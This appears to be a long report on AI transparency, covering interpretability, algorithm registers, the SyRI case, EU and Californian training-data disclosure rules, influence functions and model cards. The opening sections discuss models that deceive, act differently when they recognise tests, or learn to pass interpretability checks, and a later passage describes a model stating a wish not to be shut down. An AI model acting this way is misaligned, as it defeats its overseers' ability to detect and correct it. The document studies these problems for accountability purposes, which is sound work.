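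Training a model on bad advice in one narrow area can make it misbehave in many others. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that an internal feature associated with morally dubious characters became more active when this happened. They proposed watching for such features during training as a possible early warning. In all these cases, the developer was examining its own models. Outsiders usually cannot repeat the work because companies rarely share the internals of their most capable models.

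### How much assurance this can give

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a well-known case for relying on interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He argued that developers can't rule out deception by watching behaviour alone, because a deceptive model would behave well when it mattered. Examining the model's internals would provide independent evidence, much as a scan can reveal a disease that the patient does not report. This works best if developers don't use the results in training, so that the model does not learn to pass the test. Amodei's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

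Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, responded to this kind of hope in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025). Finding a feature for deception is evidence that a model deceives, but failing to find one is weak evidence that it does not, because current methods leave part of a network's activity unexplained and researchers may fail to recognise the relevant feature. Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards. His team had cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, reporting in March 2025 that they were worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler method, a classifier trained directly on the activations.

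Nanda makes the stronger case about what the methods can do so far. The published checks are most convincing where they found something, such as how recognising tests affected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nobody knows how often such a check would miss a serious problem, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that a model has none. Amodei's argument for looking inside models still holds despite this, because behavioural tests become less informative as models get better at recognising them.

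Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research on model internals from their criticism of the field if its main aim is scientific understanding. But a company that cites such research as a reason to release a model is making a practical claim and needs an error rate to support it. Independent groups could estimate that rate by repeating the hidden-objective rehearsal with many models, some with planted faults and some without, and counting the inspectors' missed faults and false alarms.

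## The purpose of the system: what civil society asks

A campaign group may object to the purpose of a system, while engineers and validators want to know whether the model serves that purpose. The group asks what the organisation wants to achieve, who decided that, what would count as success, and whether anyone should use the system at all. A bank could publish every curve in its credit model without answering these questions.

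According to the Panoptykon Foundation's summary of the 2020 session on the black box argument, the speakers thought the most important things to explain were a system's purpose and success criteria, which they considered more political than technical. One of them, Hong Qu, called this "often the most striking blind-spot".

Suppose a city buys software to choose which welfare recipients to inspect. The city could aim to recover the most money, to find the most errors, however small, or to find people who receive too little. Inspectors would visit different people under each aim. A data scientist can measure how well a model serves an aim but has no special authority to choose the aim.

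Reuben Binns told the session that "transparency should be proportional to power." He wanted the most disclosure where powerful organisations use AI on people with little power, and said they should not use unexplainable systems there at all. On this view, a benefits agency should disclose far more than an online bookshop, because its claimants can't go elsewhere. But the rule doesn't include a way to measure power. Under it, tax offices and police forces would also have to disclose the most, even though they have some of the better reasons for secrecy.

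Binns, in *Algorithmic accountability and public reason*, had already argued that organisations owe people a justification for automated decisions. He based his standard for a justification on the democratic ideal of public reason, which roughly requires those in power to give grounds that people with different values could all accept. A bank could honestly say that its model's purpose is to raise profits, but a refused applicant would have little reason to accept that as a justification.

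In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that counterfactual explanations and transparency promise to empower individuals but create new relationships of dependence between the public, officials and AI experts. Pamuk instead proposes explanations designed to help the public scrutinise power.

### A correct explanation of the wrong target

American health systems use algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They had access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health, which outside researchers rarely get. Their sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

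The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients (4.8 against 3.8). In a simulation of a fairer selection, sicker Black patients below the threshold replaced healthier White patients above it until those at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

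The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost the following year, without using race as an input. The health system treated that prediction as a measure of need. But care for Black patients cost 1,801 dollars a year less on average than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because Black patients had poorer access to care and worse experiences with it. The algorithm therefore ranked them as less needy. Its cost forecasts treated the two groups about equally. Black patients at the median score went on to cost 5,147 dollars, and White patients 4,995.

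An invented example shows why no explanation of the model's inputs would have exposed this. Two women have the same illnesses and differ only in the cost of their care last year, which was 12,000 dollars for the first and 6,000 dollars for the second, who couldn't get time off work for appointments. The model predicts that their care will cost 13,000 and 8,000 dollars next year, and the hospital enrols anyone whose predicted cost is above 10,000 dollars. With the first woman as the reference, a feature attribution correctly assigns the whole difference of −5,000 dollars to last year's cost. A counterfactual explanation for the second woman could be that she would have qualified if her care had cost more last year, which is also correct.

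As in the credit example, the attributions divide up the difference between two predictions. Here both predictions are of cost, and the calculation doesn't include the patient's need. The attributions can therefore be perfectly faithful to the model even if it predicts the wrong thing.

An attribution might still make someone suspicious, such as a doctor who kept seeing past spending at the top of the list. But a model that predicted illness might also rely on past spending, so she would have to find out what this model was trained to predict and then compare its scores with health records.

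Obermeyer and colleagues made that comparison and trained three new models that differed only in their target. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
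| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients but affected the models' predictive performance much less. Doctors who reviewed the original algorithm's suggestions had corrected little of the bias. The patients enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band.

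The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, which cut the measured bias by 84% without requiring a more interpretable model.

The cost target was largely public knowledge. The Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost, and academics had described similar designs. Cost was also a defensible choice, since the programme existed partly to save money. Publishing a system's purpose therefore does little unless somebody outside the organisation examines it. *Transparent to whom?* argues more generally that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience.

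The Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* advises anyone checking an algorithm to write down what an ideal one would predict before working with any data. Someone has to think of the alternative targets, but comparing them may not take many records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a method that used 1,024 patients to find which of the three targets in the table produced the least racial bias.

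### What the Dutch state kept secret about SyRI

In the Netherlands, several civil society organisations, joined by the trade union federation FNV, sued the state over SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie). The government kept secret how the system worked, though its purpose was public. SyRI linked government records to look for possible fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. Bodies such as municipalities and the tax administration could ask the social affairs minister to run it for a joint project, and it produced risk reports on people or companies that seemed worth investigating.

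The state withheld the risk model, its indicators and the data used in each project, on the grounds that citizens who knew the indicators could adjust their conduct. The law did not require the state to tell people that it had processed their data or that a risk report named them.

The state did describe the method in outline. Each indicator was worth points, with more for rarer ones, and a total below a cut-off produced no potential hit. The state called this a simple decision tree, while the campaigners alleged deep learning and data mining. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) records that the judges could not check the state's description, because the state had given them no objectively verifiable information either. They assumed in the state's favour that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the law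 allowed for it. If the state's description was accurate, SyRI was highly interpretable, but nobody outside the government could inspect it.

The court gave several reasons why the secrecy mattered:

- A person named in a risk report could hardly defend herself against it. People whom SyRI had cleared could not check that the state had used their data on proper grounds.
- Nobody outside could tell whether SyRI discriminated. The state had used it only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a risk of links based on low socio-economic status or an immigrant background.
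- The state said that an inspectorate had validated the model and its indicators, but offered no insight into how.
- Without knowing the indicators, it was harder to judge whether a project needed all its data. The law allowed 17 categories, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that they excluded.

There was also no comprehensive, independent review before each project. The court concluded that the rules on SyRI were not transparent and verifiable enough to justify the intrusion into private life, and therefore violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It declared that the rules had no binding effect.

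The judgment gives less support to campaigners who want courts to decide whether a system should exist. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing enough aim and that the law defined that aim specifically enough. The campaigners argued that SyRI projects had achieved nothing, but the court did not require the state to prove in advance that the system worked. It also declined to order the state to give the campaigners the risk model. The court objected to secrecy without other legal safeguards to compensate, so a similar system with secret indicators might be lawful if an independent body reviewed each project.

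### Public registers of algorithms

A campaign group can only question a system it knows about. A public register lists the algorithms that government bodies use and the purpose of each. The British and Dutch registers have both grown quickly, but neither shows how many systems are missing.

The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, published in 2021, gives public bodies a template for describing how and why they use a tool. It was voluntary at first and later became mandatory for central government departments. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (May 2025) counted 59 published records, 53 of them from the previous twelve months. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. The government met its target for departments to publish, by the end of 2025,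 a record for every tool within the rules that they had identified by March of that year. The target did not cover the public bodies attached to departments, which include many of the agencies that deal with citizens directly.

Nobody can work out what share of the government's tools the 125 records cover. In a written answer to parliament, *Government Departments* (2026), the minister Ian Murray acknowledged that no single mandatory mechanism counts every AI tool in use. The duty to publish is government policy, not law. Officials enforce it mainly through spending controls, which require a team to commit to publishing a record before it receives money for a tool. These controls give officials leverage over new purchases but probably less over software a department already runs. An official who worked on the rollout said in the Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance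 story* that agreement in a meeting did not mean teams would submit their records immediately.

The Dutch register is larger. Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,034 descriptions in July 2025 and 1,421 in April 2026, with 513 participating organisations by June. One entry describes a decision tree that helps the health inspectorate decide which new care providers to look at first. It gives the tool's purpose and status, classes it as an "impactful" algorithm and records that the inspectorate carried out a data protection assessment. The register covers simple rules as well as machine learning, so it could include a system like SyRI.

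Dutch members of parliament have repeatedly complained that the register is filling too slowly. In a 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, the government said that ministries had promised that by the end of that year they would register the high-risk AI systems they were using. The register's totals cannot show whether they did, because unregistered systems do not appear in them. According to another 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the Netherlands Enterprise Agency looked for its own algorithms, found 38 and published 9, bringing its total in the register to 13. Some of the others may not have needed an entry.

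Local government has had larger gaps. Gemeente.nu's older article *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes* reported that most municipalities had published no high-risk algorithms, and that some of the unpublished ones were used to detect fraud. Taking part in the register was voluntary. Even in Amsterdam, which had done the most, the city's audit office found no proper overview of which algorithms the city used, and without one a city can't complete a register even if it wants to.

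A mandatory statement can also be too vague or too hard to find to be useful. Australian government bodies have had to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025. A year later, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many departments and agencies had not made theirs easy to find or informative.

### The EU database and the rights assessment

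The AI Act creates an EU-wide database in which providers must register high-risk systems from Annex III before putting them on the market. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems. The 2024 text required a description of each system's intended purpose but not of what would count as success.

The Act lets a provider decide for itself that a system in a listed field is not high-risk, for example because it only sorts incoming benefit applications by type. In 2025 the European Commission proposed that such providers should no longer have to register. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the amendment adopted in July 2026 kept the duty to register but simplified the information that the provider has to enter. Without an entry, a campaign group might never learn of a system whose exemption it could dispute.

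The amendment's delay probably matters more than the shorter form. Like the right to explanation in Article 86, the registration duty depends on the postponed definition of a high-risk system, so a provider can argue that it has nothing to register until 2 December 2027. Until then, the number of entries will be a poor measure of how complete the database is.

After that date, systems for law enforcement, migration and border control will still be registered in a section that only the Commission and certain authorities can see, which is close to the reverse of Binns's principle. The Act's definition of AI also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so a system like SyRI might never have to appear in the database if SyRI was the simple decision tree that the state described.

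The Act also addresses campaigners' demands through the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance must complete one before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment describes how, how often and for how long the organisation will use the system, whom the system is likely to affect and how it could harm them. It also covers who will oversee the system and what happens if things go wrong, including how people can complain.

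These are useful questions, and a deployer has to answer them before anyone is harmed. But Article 27 does not require the deployer to justify using the system, define success, or compare the system with doing without it. The deployer sends the results to a supervisory authority, and only deployers that are public authorities have to put a summary in the EU database. A refused loan applicant would therefore have no right under Article 27 to read her bank's assessment.

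Article 27 also lets a deployer rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases. The Dutch state did much the same with SyRI, carrying out one data protection assessment for the legislation and none for the individual projects. The Hague District Court did not accept this without a better explanation. Article 27 is in a postponed section of the Act, so the assessment duty begins in December 2027 for Annex III systems. There is no EU-wide record yet of how well organisations meet it.

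### Reasons for secrecy, and who could look anyway

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows organisations to withhold information from its register if publication might endanger health and safety, prejudice law enforcement, damage commercial interests or let people game a process. *Designing transparency for government AI* adds the risk of cyberattacks. The Dutch Ministry of Defence told parliament in 2025 that if it found high-risk or impactful algorithms, it would first examine whether it could publish them.

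Gaming is a serious objection to disclosure when people can change what the system measures without changing what it is meant to detect. If a benefits agency announced that it checks everyone whose bank balance grows by more than a certain amount, someone hiding savings could stay just below it. The objection is much weaker for facts people can't easily change, such as age, and hardly applies to a system's purpose, success criteria or error rates. Dutch officials had themselves published a few examples of what SyRI might look for, including a benefit claimant with several lock-up garages and many newly registered vehicles. The risk of gaming can justify hiding exact indicators and thresholds, but the Dutch state used it to withhold almost everything about how SyRI worked.

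A more ordinary objection is cost. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the 2026 amendment shortened the registration form to make compliance simpler and cheaper. Finding and describing hundreds of old algorithms takes staff time, but stating a new system's purpose and success criteria should take little, because the organisation ought to have settled both before buying it.

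The speakers at the 2020 session responded to arguments for secrecy by saying that courts and public authorities are used to handling confidential information, so they can investigate a system without publishing its details, and that they have a democratic mandate to do so. The Court of Justice of the European Union later required a similar approach when a company claims that its scoring method is a trade secret. The SyRI case also supports the speakers' response, because the state's fear that citizens would adjust their conduct was a poor reason for giving the judges nothing they could verify.

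Confidential inspection cannot replace publication, however. A judge or regulator can decide whether a system is lawful, but people may reasonably oppose a lawful system, and they need to know its aims and results to do so. A government could publish a system's purpose, data categories, success criteria and error rates, show the exact indicators to an independent inspector, and publish the inspector's conclusions. Fraudsters would learn little from the published information that they couldn't already guess.

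## Training data and training choices

A bank can state its credit model's purpose clearly and still train the model on records that don't suit that purpose. For example, the model may be meant to predict which applicants will repay, but the bank has repayment records only for people it accepted, so the training data leave out everyone it refused. Staff also decide how late a payment must be before a loan counts as a default. A borrower who paid 60 days late and then cleared the debt would have defaulted under a 30-day rule but not under a 90-day rule. Staff also choose whether to drop files with missing entries, and how heavily training should penalise missing a default compared with turning away a good borrower. Later, they may retrain the model or move the cut-off.

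The developer of a language model makes similar choices on a larger scale. It collects text, mostly from the web, and filters out duplicates, spam and illegal material. In pre-training, the model learns to predict this text. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model using example answers and ratings from people or other models. Users normally don't see the filters or the instructions given to raters, though both affect what the model will say.

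Researchers who want to reproduce a result or trace a behaviour to its cause need the training data itself, or at least need to know exactly which version of each dataset the developer used. Regulators want to check the data for quality and bias, so they need records of how the provider selected and labelled it. A general description of the data is some help to regulators but hardly any to authors, who want to know whether a developer used their work. People whose personal data may be in the training set want to know the same about their data.

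Developers of leading language models used to disclose more about their training data. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that OpenAI published the composition of GPT-3's training data but not GPT-4's. Even the GPT-3 breakdown listed two collections, "Books1" and "Books2", without naming any of the books in them.

### Datasheets for datasets

In 2018 Timnit Gebru, later one of the speakers at the session on the black box argument, proposed with six colleagues that every dataset should come with a datasheet. They took the idea from electronics, where manufacturers publish the operating limits and test results of each component. The people who create a dataset answer more than fifty questions in seven groups:

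- why they made it, and who paid;
- what it contains, and what is missing;
- how they collected it, what they paid the workers who helped, and whether the people in it consented;
- how they cleaned and labelled it;
- what it is suitable for, and what it isn't;
- how they distribute it;
- who maintains it and corrects errors.

A dataset's creators answer the questions in their own words and decide how much detail to give. Gebru and her colleagues hoped the questions would make people reconsider their choices while they could still change the dataset, so they did not want software to fill in the answers. This process works best for data that somebody assembled deliberately. With billions of web pages, for example, nobody can say whether each person mentioned consented.

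In *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) recommend datasheets and criticise explainability research for neglecting data. They also suggest experiments in which researchers deliberately bias or distort a dataset, or add irrelevant samples, to see how the system changes. For example, a bank could retrain its model with and without the incomplete files and compare the refusals to see whether leaving those files out has an effect, which a datasheet can only list as a possibility.

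### Data rules for high-risk systems

Article 10 of the AI Act makes much of this voluntary practice mandatory for providers of high-risk systems, including credit models. Providers must manage their design choices, the origin of their data, and preparation steps such as labelling and cleaning. For personal data, they must also cover the original purpose of collection. They must state their assumptions about what the data measure, look for gaps, examine the data for bias that could lead to discrimination, and take steps against any they find.

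The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required them to be representative, error-free and complete, a standard no large dataset meets. The final wording is more realistic, but it leaves providers and regulators to argue about what is sufficient. The data must also suit the place where the system will operate and the people there, so a bank in Poland should be wary of a credit model trained only on Dutch borrowers.

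The provider describes the data in a technical file for the authorities, not in a public form. The Act's list of contents for that file includes the word "datasheets". Market surveillance authorities can also demand full access to the training data where their work requires it, but a refused applicant has no such right. The EU postponed the section containing Article 10 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, so there is no enforcement record yet.

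### The EU's summary of training content

The rules for general-purpose models took effect earlier, on 2 August 2025. A provider that releases such a model in the EU must publish a summary of the content used to train it, even if the model is open source. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the summary's fields, which cover every stage from pre-training to post-training.

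| Subject | What the provider enters | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Overall data | One of three size ranges for each type of content, the languages, and the latest collection date | Exact sizes and the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each one that exceeds 3% of the public data of its type | Names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences from rightsholders, and for which types of content | The rightsholders and their works |
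| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones, if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not public |
| Data from its own web crawlers | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Other domains, and individual pages |
| User data | Whether it used people's prompts or data from its other services, and which services | Amounts |
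| AI-generated data | The models that produced it | Amounts |
| Processing | How it respected opt-outs from data mining and removed illegal content | Technical details of its filters |

Small companies can list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The scope of the 10% rule caused confusion when the template appeared, according to MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*.

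The size ranges are very wide. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so one dataset in it could be 10,000 times the size of another. The advocacy group Open Future had wanted precise figures for size and composition, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticised the Commission for settling for ranges.

A larger gap affects authors. Suppose a novelist published a story on a small website. If the provider's own crawler copied the site, its domain appears in the summary only if it is among the top 10%. If the story came through Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, the provider has to name the archive but none of the sites in it. The novelist could search the archive herself only if she knew which edition the provider had used. The European Commission recommends that providers voluntarily answer rightsholders' questions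 about domains not listed in the summary.

The summary also covers the training data much better than the provider's training decisions. A provider describes how it removed illegal content but not how it selected data to make the model more capable, because the Commission wanted to keep the details of curation and training confidential. A researcher with a complete summary could still be unable to reproduce the model or explain its behavior.

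#### The first summaries

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for public summaries of training content in January 2026 and found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller providers, plus a Microsoft document that resembled the template but wasn't labelled as a summary. They used 242 checks to grade all five documents on transparency and on usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. The summary for the Swiss model family Apertus did best, with A and A+. Microsoft's document got D and F, partly because Microsoft answered a question about using public data by stating that it follows the law on personal information.

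These grades measure how well a provider completed the form, not how much a reader learns. The image company Bria got an A for usefulness, but it had trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about licensed data.

The large developers had instead published short descriptions alongside their models. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that the descriptions for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and new Mistral models gave far less detail than required. A likely reason, according to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, was that the Commission could not enforce the duty until August 2026.

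Many summaries appeared around that date. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, reports mostly C grades for transparency and C− to D for usefulness in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). According to the group, no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, and most that used Common Crawl did not give the version. Neither route would therefore have worked for the novelist. Some wording was too vague to rely on, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content.

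By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to lack one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 received a C and a D+, and the French company Pleias received an A+ for both. The count of missing summaries is preliminary because one summary can sometimes cover several related models. For example, OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be lawful if Sol is built on Luna.

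#### Enforcement

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the July 2026 amendment delayed the high-risk rules but not enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can demand documents, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

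Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A company that fails to answer risks a fine after a further request.

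Even with strict enforcement, the novelist would not find out whether a model had been trained on her story. The AI Office checks whether the provider has completed the summary properly, but does not check individual works. For questions about individual works, the European Commission refers rightsholders to mediation and the courts.

### California's training-data law

California's law, known as AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI that developers have released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and made available to Californians, so an ordinary credit-scoring model falls outside it. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website, with twelve items:

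- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose;
- the number of data points, for which a general range is enough;
- the types of data point, including any labels;
- whether the data include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
- whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- whether they include personal information;
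- whether they include aggregate information about consumers;
- whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and why;
- when the collection took place, and whether it continues;
- when the developer first used them;
- whether it used synthetic data.

Unlike the EU template, this list includes a direct question about copyright. But copyright protects most recent writing on the web, so almost any developer of a language model would have to answer yes, and the novelist would learn nothing about her story. The law does not require a list of domains, and it exempts some systems for security, aviation and national defence. It sets no penalty of its own, so the state would have to rely on more general consumer law.

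OpenAI and Anthropic responded with short, general statements. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued at the end of December 2025, arguing that the law forced it to reveal trade secrets and violated its freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had been too vague about which secrets it could lose.

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that the Californian and European laws rely too heavily on dataset descriptions for accountability, because these descriptions leave the practices, standards and rationales behind the systems hidden. This criticism is strongest for post-training, where a developer can disclose that it used human ratings without revealing what it told the raters to reward. Those instructions may explain a model's behaviour better than the size of its dataset does.

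### Tracing one output to its training examples

A summary describes the training data as a whole, but a researcher may want to know which examples led to a particular output. The researcher could remove an example, retrain the model and compare the results, but repeating this for every example would take far too much computation. To avoid this, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted the influence function, an older statistical tool, to machine learning in 2017. It estimates the effect of removing an example without retraining the model.

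Training looks for parameters, the numbers inside the model, that make its average error, or loss *L*, as small as possible. Suppose the developer gave one training example *z* slightly more weight. The influence function estimates how fast the loss on an output of interest, *z*′, would change:

$$I(z,z')=-\nabla L(z',\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

*θ̂* stands for the trained parameters. The last factor describes how the loss on the training example changes with the parameters. *H*, the Hessian, measures how sharply the loss over the whole training set curves as they change. Together with the minus sign, these two factors estimate how the parameters would move if the example had more weight, and the first factor gives the resulting change in the loss on *z*′. A negative result means that extra weight on the example makes the output more likely. With *n* training examples,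 removing one changes its weight by −1/*n*.

In the simplest case, the model is just the average number of missed payments among 100 past borrowers. The average is 2, and one borrower missed 12. That is 10 above the average, so the method predicts that removing his record would lower the average by 10/100, or 0.100. Recalculating from the other 99 borrowers gives a drop of 0.101.

An engineer at a bank could use this to find the past loans that most lowered an applicant's score, then check them for labelling errors. The calculation is much harder for a language model, because *H* has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, *H* has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries.

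Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic reached that size in 2023 by approximating *H* with much smaller blocks. They still had to process every training passage they wanted to compare, so they searched only part of the data. In one test, they looked for the passages that most influenced an answer expressing a wish not to be shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passage shared some words with the answer but was otherwise irrelevant. For the largest model, the most influential passages were about survival and machines with humanlike emotions. Influence was also spread over many passages, so no single source explained the answer.

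The estimates are less reliable for neural networks than the borrower example suggests. Juhan Bae and colleagues found in 2022 that they often match the results of real retraining poorly. They come closer to predicting what happens if a developer slightly adjusts the finished model to fit one example less closely while keeping its other behaviour much the same. The estimates are still useful for forming hypotheses, but they are weak evidence that a model would have answered differently if a particular document had not been in its training data.

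#### Searching the training text

OLMoTrace, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released in April 2025, takes a simpler approach. It compares an answer from one of the institute's open OLMo models with the model's full training text, which contains trillions of tokens. It finds stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training text, keeps the long and unusual ones, and displays documents that contain them. This takes seconds because the institute has indexed the text in advance, sorting every position by the words that follow it, as in a dictionary.

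A match proves that the passage was in the training data, which is what an author wants to know. It does not prove that the answer is true or that the document caused it, since the model may have learned the same words elsewhere. A document may still have influenced the answer if there is no match, because a model can paraphrase or translate what it has learned.

Influence functions can detect paraphrases but handle repetition poorly. If a thousand pages state the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each page scores near zero even though the model learned the fact from all of them together. A low score for the novelist's story would therefore not show that the model learned nothing from it.

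Both methods require the training data, and influence functions also require the model's parameters, so outsiders can't apply them to most commercial models. Outsiders can instead try to make a model reproduce a text. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter book, but that the models they tested had not memorised most books. If a model reproduces long passages verbatim, that is strong evidence that it trained on the book or on copies of it, but failing to extract any passages proves very little.

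### Privacy, copyright and trade secrets

If a bank told a refused applicant which past loans had lowered her score, it would reveal other borrowers' finances. The AI Act avoids this by giving the authorities, instead of the applicant, access to the training data. Checking for bias creates a different privacy problem, because a provider can't test whether its data disadvantage an ethnic group without knowing people's ethnicity. The Act allows providers to use such sensitive data, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough.

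California's law requires only a statement of whether the data include personal information. The EU summary gives somewhat more detail about user data, but the European Commission notes that it does not replace a provider's obligations to people under data protection law. A person can still ask a provider whether it holds their data, though the provider may be able to reply that it can't identify them among billions of documents.

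Researchers can also find harmful material in open data that a summary would miss. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image models, and its creators withdrew it. Researchers could find the links because the dataset was public, but anyone else could have found and followed them too.

Disclosure can also give copyright owners grounds to sue. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Authors could then search a list of nearly half a million works for their own, but the list came from the lawsuit rather than a transparency law. The EU and California require developers to disclose information about their training data even if they might be sued as a result, but not in enough detail to identify a book.

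The EU settled the conflict with trade secrets mainly through the template, which requires the least detail where secrecy matters most commercially. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, by contrast, the Court of Justice left it to an authority or court to weigh a company's secrets against one person's rights. A fixed template is quicker and treats providers alike, but an author with a good reason to know more can't use it to get a fuller answer. California's law has no explicit exception for trade secrets, which is why xAI took the issue to court.

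Providers could let authors check whether a domain or passage was in the training text without publishing the full dataset. The Commission's voluntary procedure for unlisted domains is close to this, and OLMoTrace suggests that searching trillions of tokens need not be slow. Providers would have to limit the number of queries so that nobody could reconstruct the data. A larger obstacle is that every "yes" could become evidence in a copyright claim, so few providers are likely to offer such a service unless a law requires it.

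## Documentation and test results

The last item on the civil society list from 2020 was documentation, including test results. Even a provider that chooses its training data carefully doesn't know how often its credit model is wrong, or about whom, until it tests the model and records the results.

Regulators and auditors usually want documentation and test results more than an account of the model's internals. *AI Governance Roundtable #2* (Chen, 2024) reports on a discussion in Singapore among companies, officials and academics, and lists the evidence regulators need to show that the data and the model's performance comply with the law. A regulator can see from test results that a credit model wrongly refuses too many self-employed people, without knowing how the model calculates a score.

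Test results are also easier to check than post-hoc explanations. An inspector with the same model and data can repeat a test, but there is no accepted way to measure whether such an explanation is correct. A dated record shows what the provider knew at the time. If the provider's own test showed a high error rate for one group before the sale, the provider can't later claim it didn't know. But test results cover only what somebody thought to test. Doctors found the asthma problem in the pneumonia model by reading the model, and an overall accuracy figure would not have revealed it.

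### What a model card contains

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues proposed the format in a paper published in 2019, with nine sections. For a credit model, a provider might fill them in like this:

| Section | What the provider writes | What a bank can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Whether it is running the version that the provider tested |
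| Intended use | Consumer loans to adults in one country; not mortgages or hiring | Whether its own use falls outside these limits |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect results, such as age or type of employment | Whether the list omits a group among its customers |
| Metrics | How the provider counts errors, and at which cut-off | Whether the measure suits the bank's purpose |
| Evaluation data | Which past loans the provider used for testing, and why | Whether those borrowers resemble its applicants |
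| Training data | Where the training records came from and whom they cover | Whether the test used separate records |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Whether the model does much worse for some people |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps to reduce them | Whether it needs safeguards of its own |
| Caveats and recommendations | Known limits and tests still to run | What to test before launch |

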